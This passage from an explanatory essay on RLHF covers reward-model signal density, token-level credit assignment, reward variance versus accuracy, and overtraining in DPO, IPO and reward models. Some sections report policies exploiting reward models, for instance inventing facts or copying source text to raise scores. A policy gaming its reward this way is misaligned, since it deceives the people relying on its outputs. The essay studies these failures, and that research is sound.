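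The theory fits Enduro better than it fits the synthetic results, where the program compared clips strictly by total reward. It is also hard to reconcile with the contractors' instructions to judge only what happened in the clip. Some of the shaping came from the researchers, who wrote the advice about Ant standing upright. That advice would probably have helped a hand-written reward too, although Ant's true reward included a bonus for staying upright that was less useful.

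Errors in an estimated advantage can make a policy end a task at the wrong time, as can an arbitrary constant added to every step's reward. The policy may repeat a loop of actions forever if the loop's estimated advantages add up to a positive total, or end the task too soon if every loop's total is negative. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers, including Christiano's team, often make all episodes the same length.

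### The same ratio for language models

Language model training divides the work between people and the reward model in the same way, but the ratio of human judgments to training outputs is very different. In the table, an output is a 25-step clip for Atari and a written answer for language models.

| Project | Human judgments | Outputs in one training run | Outputs per judgment | Outputs people judged, relative to the run |
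|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 pairs | 2 million | 360 | 0.6% |
| Writing style, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 5,000 choices among four | 2 million | 400 | 1% |
| Summaries, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 60,000 choices among four | 2 million | 33 | 12% |
| Summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | about 64,000 pairs | 1 million | 16 | 13% |
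| InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 33,207 rankings of four to nine | 256,000 | 8 | 52–117% |

The last column is a rough upper estimate, since raters saw some outputs more than once. For InstructGPT, the labelers ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 answers, about as many as the policy generated in a training run. Their rankings contain more pairwise comparisons than there were training answers. The claim that people need to see less than 1% of what the policy does therefore holds for the Atari games but not for InstructGPT.

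During reinforcement learning, the policy answered each of 31,144 unlabelled prompts about eight times. If OpenAI had asked labellers to judge these answers directly, the run would have had to stop and wait for them after each of its 500 batches. The reward model avoided these delays and could be reused without more human labelling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes using a single reward model to train policies of all three sizes, and OpenAI also used reward model scores to choose between versions of its supervised models.

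The ratio fell partly because the goals became broader. Making a text sound positive is a single, simple goal, like a backflip, and 5,000 judgments were enough, since raters did not clearly prefer a policy trained with 20,000. Good summaries took far more judgments, and InstructGPT had to handle tasks ranging from brainstorming to classification.

Language models also need less reinforcement learning. The 2017 policies started as random networks, so the Hopper policy had to learn from the reward how to move as well as where to go. GPT-3 could already write, and OpenAI describes training it on human feedback as a way to "unlock" abilities it already had. The few hundred comparisons for a robot and the tens of thousands for a language model therefore supported different kinds of learning.

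Labour and computing stayed roughly in balance when the method was applied to summarization, at least at first. In 2017, training an agent on an Atari game took about five hours of labelers' time and one GPU-day. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports thousands of hours of labelers' time and about 320 GPU-days to train its larger policy, so both had grown by a factor of several hundred, though on different hardware.

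A learned reward can speed up early training for language models too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an experiment in which a program that scored how positive a text was replaced the human rater. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated judgments, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores, and it sometimes improved faster early in training. Such tests are possible only when the true reward is known. InstructGPT had no known true reward, so OpenAI had to ask people again, including some who had supplied none of the training comparisons, whether the final answers were better.

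## Three senses in which the signal is dense

People who call a reward model's signal "dense" can mean three things. Coverage is the share of the policy's outputs that receive a score. Resolution is how finely the scores divide each output, from one score for a whole answer down to one for every word. Separation is how far apart the scores are for the outputs the policy is likely to produce. A signal can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, if a policy writes four 100-word answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and the reward model gives each answer a single score, the signal has full coverage but low resolution.

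| Feedback on the four answers | Coverage | Resolution | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher marks every sentence of one answer and never reads the rest | One in four | Every sentence | None between answers |
| A reward model scores them 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 | All | Whole answer | Very small |
| A reward model scores them 0, 1, 3 and 4 | All | Whole answer | Large |
| A program deducts one point for every word | All | Every word | None |

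The program applies deductions to every word, but the policy learns nothing from them here. Each of the four answers totals −100, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each.

Every reward model has coverage, because the network scores any output, including outputs unlike any that raters have judged. Coverage let a few thousand comparisons steer a training run of 50 million steps. But the scores for unfamiliar outputs may be worthless, so full coverage does not mean that human judgment guides everything the policy does. Resolution and separation differ between reward models and affect how fast a policy learns.

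### One score per finished answer

The reward models for games and robots gave a reward at every time step, although raters had judged only whole clips. A standard language reward model gives one number for a finished answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as a reward for each token, meaning each word or piece of a word:

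rₜ = R(x, y) if t is the last token, and 0 otherwise.

Developers often add a KL penalty at every token, but the penalty carries no information about which tokens made the answer good.

This leaves a credit-assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which of many actions earned a reward that came at the end. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the basic policy-gradient update becomes

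(R(x, y) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

with the same factor for every token. Suppose a 200-token letter to a landlord scores 5 against a baseline of 3 but contains a false claim about the law. The update makes the false claim more probable along with everything else. Training corrects this only if letters with the claim score lower on average than letters without it, and it can take many letters for that difference to show.

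The problem gets worse with length. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, and varied the required length from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With a single score at the end, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and often lost a good policy it had already found. The runs on long reviews that did not fail generally did as well as those on short ones.

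PPO already reduces the problem with a value model, a second network that predicts from an unfinished answer what reward the finished one will get. If the prediction is 4 before the false claim and 2.5 after it, the claim can receive a credit of −1.5. But the value model has to learn from the same end-of-answer scores. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) also gives the value model other answers and the rewards they received. This made its credit for individual tokens more accurate, and policies improved faster. The method applies to any reward that comes at the end, whether or not it was learned from comparisons.

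### Making the rewards finer

Chan and colleagues split up the reward model's score using information the network has already computed. Language models and reward models use attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal representation of the text. The method takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, rescales them to add up to 1, and gives each token its share of the score:

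rₜ = αₜ · R(x, y).

If an answer scores 6 and one word has a weight of 0.5, that word's reward is 3. The rewards for all the words add up to the answer's original score, so the best policy does not change.

The researchers compared this with a single score at the end and with a score spread evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Single score at the end | Spread evenly | Shared by attention |
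|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Replies to a single message | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Spreading the reward evenly across tokens adds no information about which tokens mattered, yet it produced most of the gain on replies, so much of that gain probably came from giving rewards earlier rather than to the right words. The attention weights clearly helped on film reviews. An automatic judge also chose the attention-trained policy's replies over the ordinary policy's 69% of the time.

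Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole answer's score. The false claim in a good letter still earns a positive reward, and perhaps a large one if the reward model gives it a lot of weight. *RED* (2024) allows rewards of both signs by scoring the answer after each token and using the change:

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

These changes add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of the prompt alone. But reward models usually learn from finished answers, so their scores for half a sentence may be unreliable.

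Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used the same kind of difference, one sentence at a time, to make GPT-2 less toxic. The scores came from Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward per output and to 0.081 with one reward per sentence. Both versions used the same detector, so this is good evidence that the finer resolution helped, even though the outputs were at most 48 tokens long.

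Later methods estimate each token's contribution in other ways:

- *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that pays each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which participants could join.
- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) calculates which change at each position would raise the reward model's score, and compares it with the change that the policy update would make there.
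- Reinforced Token Optimization, which *ARCA* (2026) summarises, fits a second language model directly to the comparisons. It rewards a token according to how much more probable this model makes it than a reference model does.

People can also supply the finer feedback themselves. In a second experiment, on answering questions from passages, Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark the irrelevant or false parts of an answer and say what information was missing. They trained one reward model to judge the relevance of each part of a sentence, another to judge the facts in each sentence, and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer. Marking one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers in pairs. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while a model trained on overall preferences was 57.2% accurate on its own task.

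Human judges preferred answers from the model trained with this detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases, preferred answers from the model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from asking about specific kinds of error rather than from the feedback's higher resolution.

Finer rewards can also make training less stable. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing the score among single tokens can amplify the reward model's errors when raters have judged only whole answers. They replaced each sentence with alternatives and used the resulting changes in the score to divide it among sentences. They then divided each sentence's share among its tokens.

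Chen and colleagues tested the steps separately and together on a policy with 9 billion parameters. When updates were large, dividing the score only among tokens was more likely to destabilise early training than dividing it only among sentences. However, the token version ended with a higher reward, and using both steps gave the highest. A language model acting as judge rated the combined method better than ordinary RLHF in about 53% of cases and worse in 36.5%.

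### Do finer rewards create new openings for exploitation?

Dividing up a score without changing its total leaves the reward model overrating the same answers as before, but more efficient training may find those answers sooner. Chan and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. They saw no extra over-optimisation but say they did not explore it fully. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the version with the highest reward also moved furthest from the starting policy, so some of its higher reward may simply reflect more optimisation.

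Finer rewards can give a policy new ways to exploit the reward model if they change the total reward. The relevance model of Wu and colleagues gave +1 for each sentence part without an error and −1 for each part with one. A policy could in principle increase its total reward by writing many short, harmless clauses. In practice it would have gained little, because the model marked errors in about half of the parts.

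The policy could exploit the reward models more easily when one of the three was missing. Without the relevance model, it copied large amounts of text from the passages, its answers became about 75% longer, and the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Without the factual model, it answered without using the passages and made up many facts, while its relevance score rose from 0.52 to 0.72. None of these experiments tracked human judgments throughout training, so they do not show whether finer rewards lead to more exploitation overall.

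### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

Comparisons may contain more information about individual steps than the usual model assumes. If raters judge a clip by the regret of its decisions rather than by the reward it collected, the fitted function is closer to the optimal advantage function than to a reward function.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower total reward because of the scrape, but most people would probably prefer it.

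To test this idea, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had shown that they understood the game. Regret predicted these preferences slightly better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, while guessing gave 0.69. When there were few preferences, reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted with the total-reward model. Both models did well with the full dataset. The participants had just learned the game's exact rewards, so the result may not carry over to people who rate written answers.

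An advantage is easier to learn from because, as in the maze, it already includes the later consequences of each action. Knox and colleagues point out that a policy with the exact advantage needs no further reinforcement learning, because it can choose the action with the highest advantage.

This would also explain why developers often train a chatbot's policy to maximise the score of each reply without counting the rewards of later turns. If the score is an ordinary reward, training this way could discourage a clarifying question that leads to a better answer later. If the score is an advantage, the rater has already taken the later turns into account, so maximising each reply's score is correct. The advantage interpretation applies to whole replies and does not show which tokens in a reply deserve the credit.

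Treating the fitted function as an advantage has limits too:

- The theory assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know little about the task.
- An advantage depends on the environment. If someone moves the maze's exit, the old advantage still favours steps towards the old one, while a cost of one point per step remains correct.

Knox and colleagues also measured how often errors in an estimated advantage lead to endless loops or early stopping. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, they compared using the estimate as a reward with choosing the action with the highest estimate. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the most rewarding loop's total reward was positive or negative. Including clips that continued after the task had ended, with zero reward for the extra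 steps, reduced the errors but did not remove them.

### Why an accurate reward model can produce slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure separation by reward variance:

Var(x) = average of [r(x, y) − r̄(x)]²,

where the average is over answers y that the policy gives to prompt x, and r̄(x) is their mean score. If the policy is equally likely to write each of the four answers about the sky, scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4 have a variance of 2.5, while scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 have a variance of 0.000125. Both sets of scores put the answers in the same order, so a test of accuracy cannot tell them apart.

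In policy-gradient training, if all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every score is close to the baseline, so the updates are small. The objective is then almost flat, meaning that small changes to the policy hardly affect the average reward.

Razin and colleagues prove a minimum for the training time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3),

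where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen increase, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If C stays the same, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to both the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, and the gold reward, the standard it stands in for.

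The proof shows that low variance limits both the gradient's initial size and how fast it can grow. The limit on growth is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

A second theorem shows that learning can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. It applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one with which training raises it much faster. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above the rest and ranks the others in the wrong order.

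Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the noise in the estimated gradients. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results. In best-of-n sampling, how far apart the scores are does not matter, because only their order determines which answer the user sees, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The experiment on variance and accuracy

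To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong public reward model supplied the gold reward in place of people. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold reward, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the starting policy (on-policy) rather than an existing dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 for half of the prompts. All the rewards were on a common scale.

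| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
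| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. Early in training, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and then with that policy fine-tuned on different data. The next table shows how strongly each property correlated with the reward gained after half a pass through the prompts. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

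| Property and reward gained | 2.8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | 1 billion, different fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and proxy reward | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Variance and gold reward | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers and gold reward | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers and gold reward | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.51 |
| Variance combined with accuracy, and gold reward | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

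Variance predicted gains in proxy reward well, as the theorem suggests, but gains in gold reward less reliably. Each correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In the first experiment, the five ordinary proxies ranked the same by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so we can't tell from them which property mattered more. In the third experiment, the two rankings differed, and variance predicted little about gold reward. Razin and colleagues attribute this weak prediction to the proxies' similar variances in that experiment.

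The evidence therefore supports the claim that very low variance slows training, but it does not support choosing a reward model by variance alone. A further test with four public reward models supports this conclusion. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, because variance depends on which answers a policy is likely to write.

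The less accurate proxies lost their early lead with longer training. The gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy trained on a proxy than when it trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the proxy's errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence, so they changed less for the same improvement.

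## Repeated training on the same feedback

A developer with a few hundred human judgments can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the judgments, making several complete passes, or epochs, over them. This takes little compute and is easy to run because it needs no second network, newly sampled answers or reinforcement learning. However, only the answers in the dataset have feedback, so if the policy develops a new flaw during training, nothing in the data corrects it.

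The simplest version is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. It minimises −log π(y_c | x), the negative log-probability of the chosen answer, and ignores the rejected answer. Suppose a labeler preferred a letter to a landlord, despite its clumsy opening, because the alternative contained a false legal claim. Imitation raises the probability of everything in the preferred letter, including the clumsy opening, and gives the policy no information about the false claim. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both the chosen and rejected answers.

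### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is average reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the formula multiplies the odds of "yes" by e, which turns 50% into the 73% of the earlier example. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards and gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal:

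r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x)] ).

- The ratio π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x) is how many times more probable the chosen answer has become since training began. Its logarithm times β is the chosen answer's implicit reward.
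- The second ratio gives the rejected answer's implicit reward in the same way. Subtracting it leaves the gap between the two.
- β sets the exchange rate between probability and reward. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from its starting point to produce the same gap.
- The outer −log σ is the cross-entropy loss from reward model training, so it is small when the gap strongly favours the answer people chose.

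Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. The gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which implies only a 53% chance that a person prefers the chosen answer. To imply 95%, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of 19¹⁰, about six trillion. Small changes per token can produce this shift, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the ratio grows this much when each token of the chosen one becomes about 8% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 7% less.

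The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, the pairs that the model predicts worst get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

### Why extra passes do harm

Overtraining means making so many passes over the same feedback that the model fits quirks of that feedback and gets worse on new cases. It has the same cause in a reward model and in a policy trained with DPO, because both use the same loss. The slope of that loss with respect to the score gap Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which is never zero. If the dataset records one fixed winner for a pair, the loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, and every further pass widens the gap a little more.

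The table shows one pair whose scores start equal and move independently with a step size of 1. The last column gives the model's average loss when it predicts new raters' choices, assuming that 70% of people would make the recorded choice.

| Passes | Gap Δ | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss on the recorded choice | Average loss on new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
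| 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 0.0050 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 99.95% | 0.00050 | 2.28 |

After n passes, the gap between the two rewards is roughly ln(2n), so it grows slowly but without limit. By the third pass, the model's loss on new raters' judgments is already higher than a coin toss would give, even though its training loss is still falling. The exact turning point depends on the step size. If the data recorded all the votes, seven to three, the loss would have a minimum at a finite gap and extra passes would do no harm, but most datasets record only one judgment per pair.

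Imitation has a similar flaw. Its loss reaches zero only when the policy assigns the example answer a probability of 100%, so further passes push the policy towards reproducing the example word for word.

In a real network the pairs share parameters, and pairs that push scores in different directions limit each other's gaps. This protects pairs that resemble many others in the data, but not rare ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. A dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons split about 731 to 269, so their gap settles close to the true value of 1. The single comparison has only one winner, so its gap grows without limit in that answer's favour. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning. If it does, the fully trained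 reward model ranks it top, and a policy that maximises the score always gives an answer whose true reward is 0.

The same example shows why stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If the third answer won its only comparison, its net count is 1, against about 461 for the first answer, so the first answer correctly ranks highest. The third answer could overtake it only after many more steps.

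A growing gap between scores does not always change behaviour, though. In the table, the model gives the more popular answer the higher score after one pass and after a thousand, and only its confidence is wrong. This error would hardly matter for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. It matters more when the size of the gap determines how far a policy moves.

### How DPO loses its tie to the starting policy

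In DPO, the reward gap between two answers determines how far training shifts their relative probabilities. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider two answers of which people always prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model can match this preference only with an infinite reward gap. The formula for the best policy divides the gap by β, the weight of the KL penalty, but an infinite gap remains infinite after the division. The second answer therefore gets zero probability whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty has no effect.

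People rarely all prefer the same answer, but small samples often make it look as if they do. A pair with only one rater always looks unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it about half the time.

Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its formula for the best policy is identical. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model or stop training it before the gaps between its rewards get large. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the policy's odds shift by at most a factor of 2.7, however long the reinforcement learning runs. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though developers can still stop DPO itself early. The argument is theoretical and is not based on measurements of the two methods on language models.

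Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L = ( log [π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x)] − log [π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x)] − 1/(2β) )².

The loss is now lowest at a finite gap. With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, so training raises the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If a further pass overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and moves the policy back toward it.

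In this example, two answers start at 50% each and all raters prefer the first. The table shows where each method ends up after unlimited training.

| β | Probability of the preferred answer under DPO | Under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations. They trained each method to choose among three answers, using one comparison in which A beat B, one in which B beat C and one in which A beat C. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on always giving A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform starting policy when β was large. DPO also drives an answer's probability to zero if the answer never wins a comparison. Such answers should be common in real data, where most answers appear only once or twice and half the answers in any set of pairs lose. The paper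 has no experiments on language models.

IPO also has weaknesses. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that it sets the same target for every pair. Training therefore pushes two nearly equal answers as far apart as a good answer and a terrible one, which exaggerates the small difference and wastes much of the information in the large one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more basic objection that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not how far either probability moves. If both start at 10%, training could reduce them to 1.48% and 0.01% and still meet the target ratio of 148, with the lost probability going to answers that no one has judged.

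### What happens to policies

In the supervised stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI made sixteen passes over roughly 13,000 training prompts. The validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) began to rise after the first pass, but OpenAI continued because more passes improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings people gave.

The likely reason is that validation loss measures how much probability the policy gives to a labeler's exact wording, rather than the quality of the policy's writing. There are many good ways to write a letter of complaint. A policy that settles on one gives less probability to the others, so its validation loss rises even if its letters have improved. The model was overfitted by the usual definition, but people liked the results better. A rising validation loss is therefore weak evidence against extra passes of imitation.

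Policies trained with DPO can get worse even before they see any comparison twice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset. When β let the policy move far from its starting point, quality typically peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then fell.

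Repetition therefore can't be the only cause of the decline, and neither can a gap that grows without limit. SLiC's loss stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size, yet SLiC performed about as badly as DPO. IPO did better, keeping the policy closer to its starting point for the same β and showing little or no decline with the largest model. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately under all three methods.

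Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If A and B started out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely, whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and the unjudged answer C 98%. Real prompts have an astronomical number of possible answers, of which usually only two are judged. In a toy task with a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the comparison became less likely.

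In the summarisation runs, quality first rose while the probability of the preferred answer fell, and declined only later, so a falling probability is not in itself a bad sign. This makes the damage hard to detect from training metrics. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards was clearly related to summary quality. To detect the damage, a developer has to generate new answers and have someone judge them.

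Smaller models also relied more on simple features of the data. The researchers measured how well the length of a summary alone predicted its implicit reward, and found the link strongest in the 1-billion-parameter model and in runs that kept the policy close to its starting point. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not prevent the decline. This evidence comes mainly from one summarisation dataset and an automatic judge, although the paper reports similar trends with another model and on dialogue data. It does not settle how DPO compares with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, because reward models fail too.

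### What happens to reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the cleanest test of repetition against fresh data in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on various amounts of this data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

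One possible explanation for the threshold was that small datasets gave the network too few updates. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four passes over the same data instead of one, which quadruples the updates without adding information. The gold reward of the resulting policies did not change. One pass over four times as many comparisons, with the same number of updates, led to substantially higher gold reward, so the reward models had needed more comparisons rather than more updates.

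The threshold of 2,000 comparisons doesn't apply to every task. The prompts behind it covered a broad range of instructions, whereas Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 900 comparisons. Larger reward models did not need far fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but the researchers who reported it say this contradicts other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up.

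Four passes may have done no harm in this experiment because the labeling model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no random mistakes. If more training on such data keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores, it at least does so in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues also used a 6-billion-parameter model in place of people, but they drew each label at random from its predicted probabilities, so the less-preferred answer sometimes won. Their reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, began to overfit after one or two passes. The two studies differ in their data and in what they measured, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that noise in the labels, which human labels also contain, makes repetition harmful.

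A single pass over a dataset can also repeat data. When an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine answers, each answer appeared in eight of the resulting pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs could update the reward model on it eight separate times. This repetition caused overfitting, which OpenAI fixed by putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single update. The change also reduced computation because the network had to process each answer only once.

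Zhu and colleagues tried to make longer training safe by softening the labels. After each pass, their method replaces the label ℓ of a comparison, which starts at 1 for the recorded winner, with a blend of the old label and the reward model's current prediction p:

new ℓ = (1 − λ) · ℓ + λ · p.

With λ = 0.7, the value used for neural networks, the label drops from 1 to 0.72 if the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance after the first pass. The loss on that pair now has a minimum, at a score gap of ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. Where the data contains many similar comparisons, the scores move quickly and the prediction becomes confident before the label has softened much. For a rare comparison, the scores barely move, so the label drifts towards one half and the comparison loses its influence. This is appropriate for the single win in the three-answer example, which was due to luck.

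With softened labels, the loss on new comparisons kept falling over many passes. Policies trained against the resulting reward models also kept improving, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, whereas those trained against ordinary reward models began to decline within a few thousand steps. However, the policy had only 125 million parameters, and the researchers restored the best version of the reward model after each pass, which is itself a safeguard. Softening labels also does nothing about a bias that most raters share, because the bias appears in thousands of comparisons and the method therefore treats it as well-established.

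### When a hundred examples are enough

Small datasets can still be useful. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information, but a written comment can describe a fault and how to fix it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues collected 100 such comments on summaries of Reddit posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). InstructGPT wrote each summary, one of the researchers commented on it, and InstructGPT then wrote twenty revisions. The researchers used an automatic similarity measure to choose the revision closest to each comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

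Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the Reddit users 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

| Model | Preferred to the Reddit users' summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts | 44% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revised summaries | 51% |

Most of the rise from 19% to 51% came from copying 100 drafts by InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The comments account for the last 7 points, a difference that is uncertain with 100 test posts. The result is a strong demonstration of how little data it takes to bring out an ability GPT-3 already had, but it is weaker evidence that 100 comments can replace thousands of comparisons, because the drafts drew on the far larger amount of human work behind InstructGPT.

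*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, reported less encouraging results. Crowdworkers wrote the comments, and the human summaries used for comparison were much better than before. This time, a model fine-tuned on 100 revisions did worse than the instruction-following model that had written the drafts. When the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 revisions, evaluators preferred its summaries to the human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on 5,000 human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the drafts.

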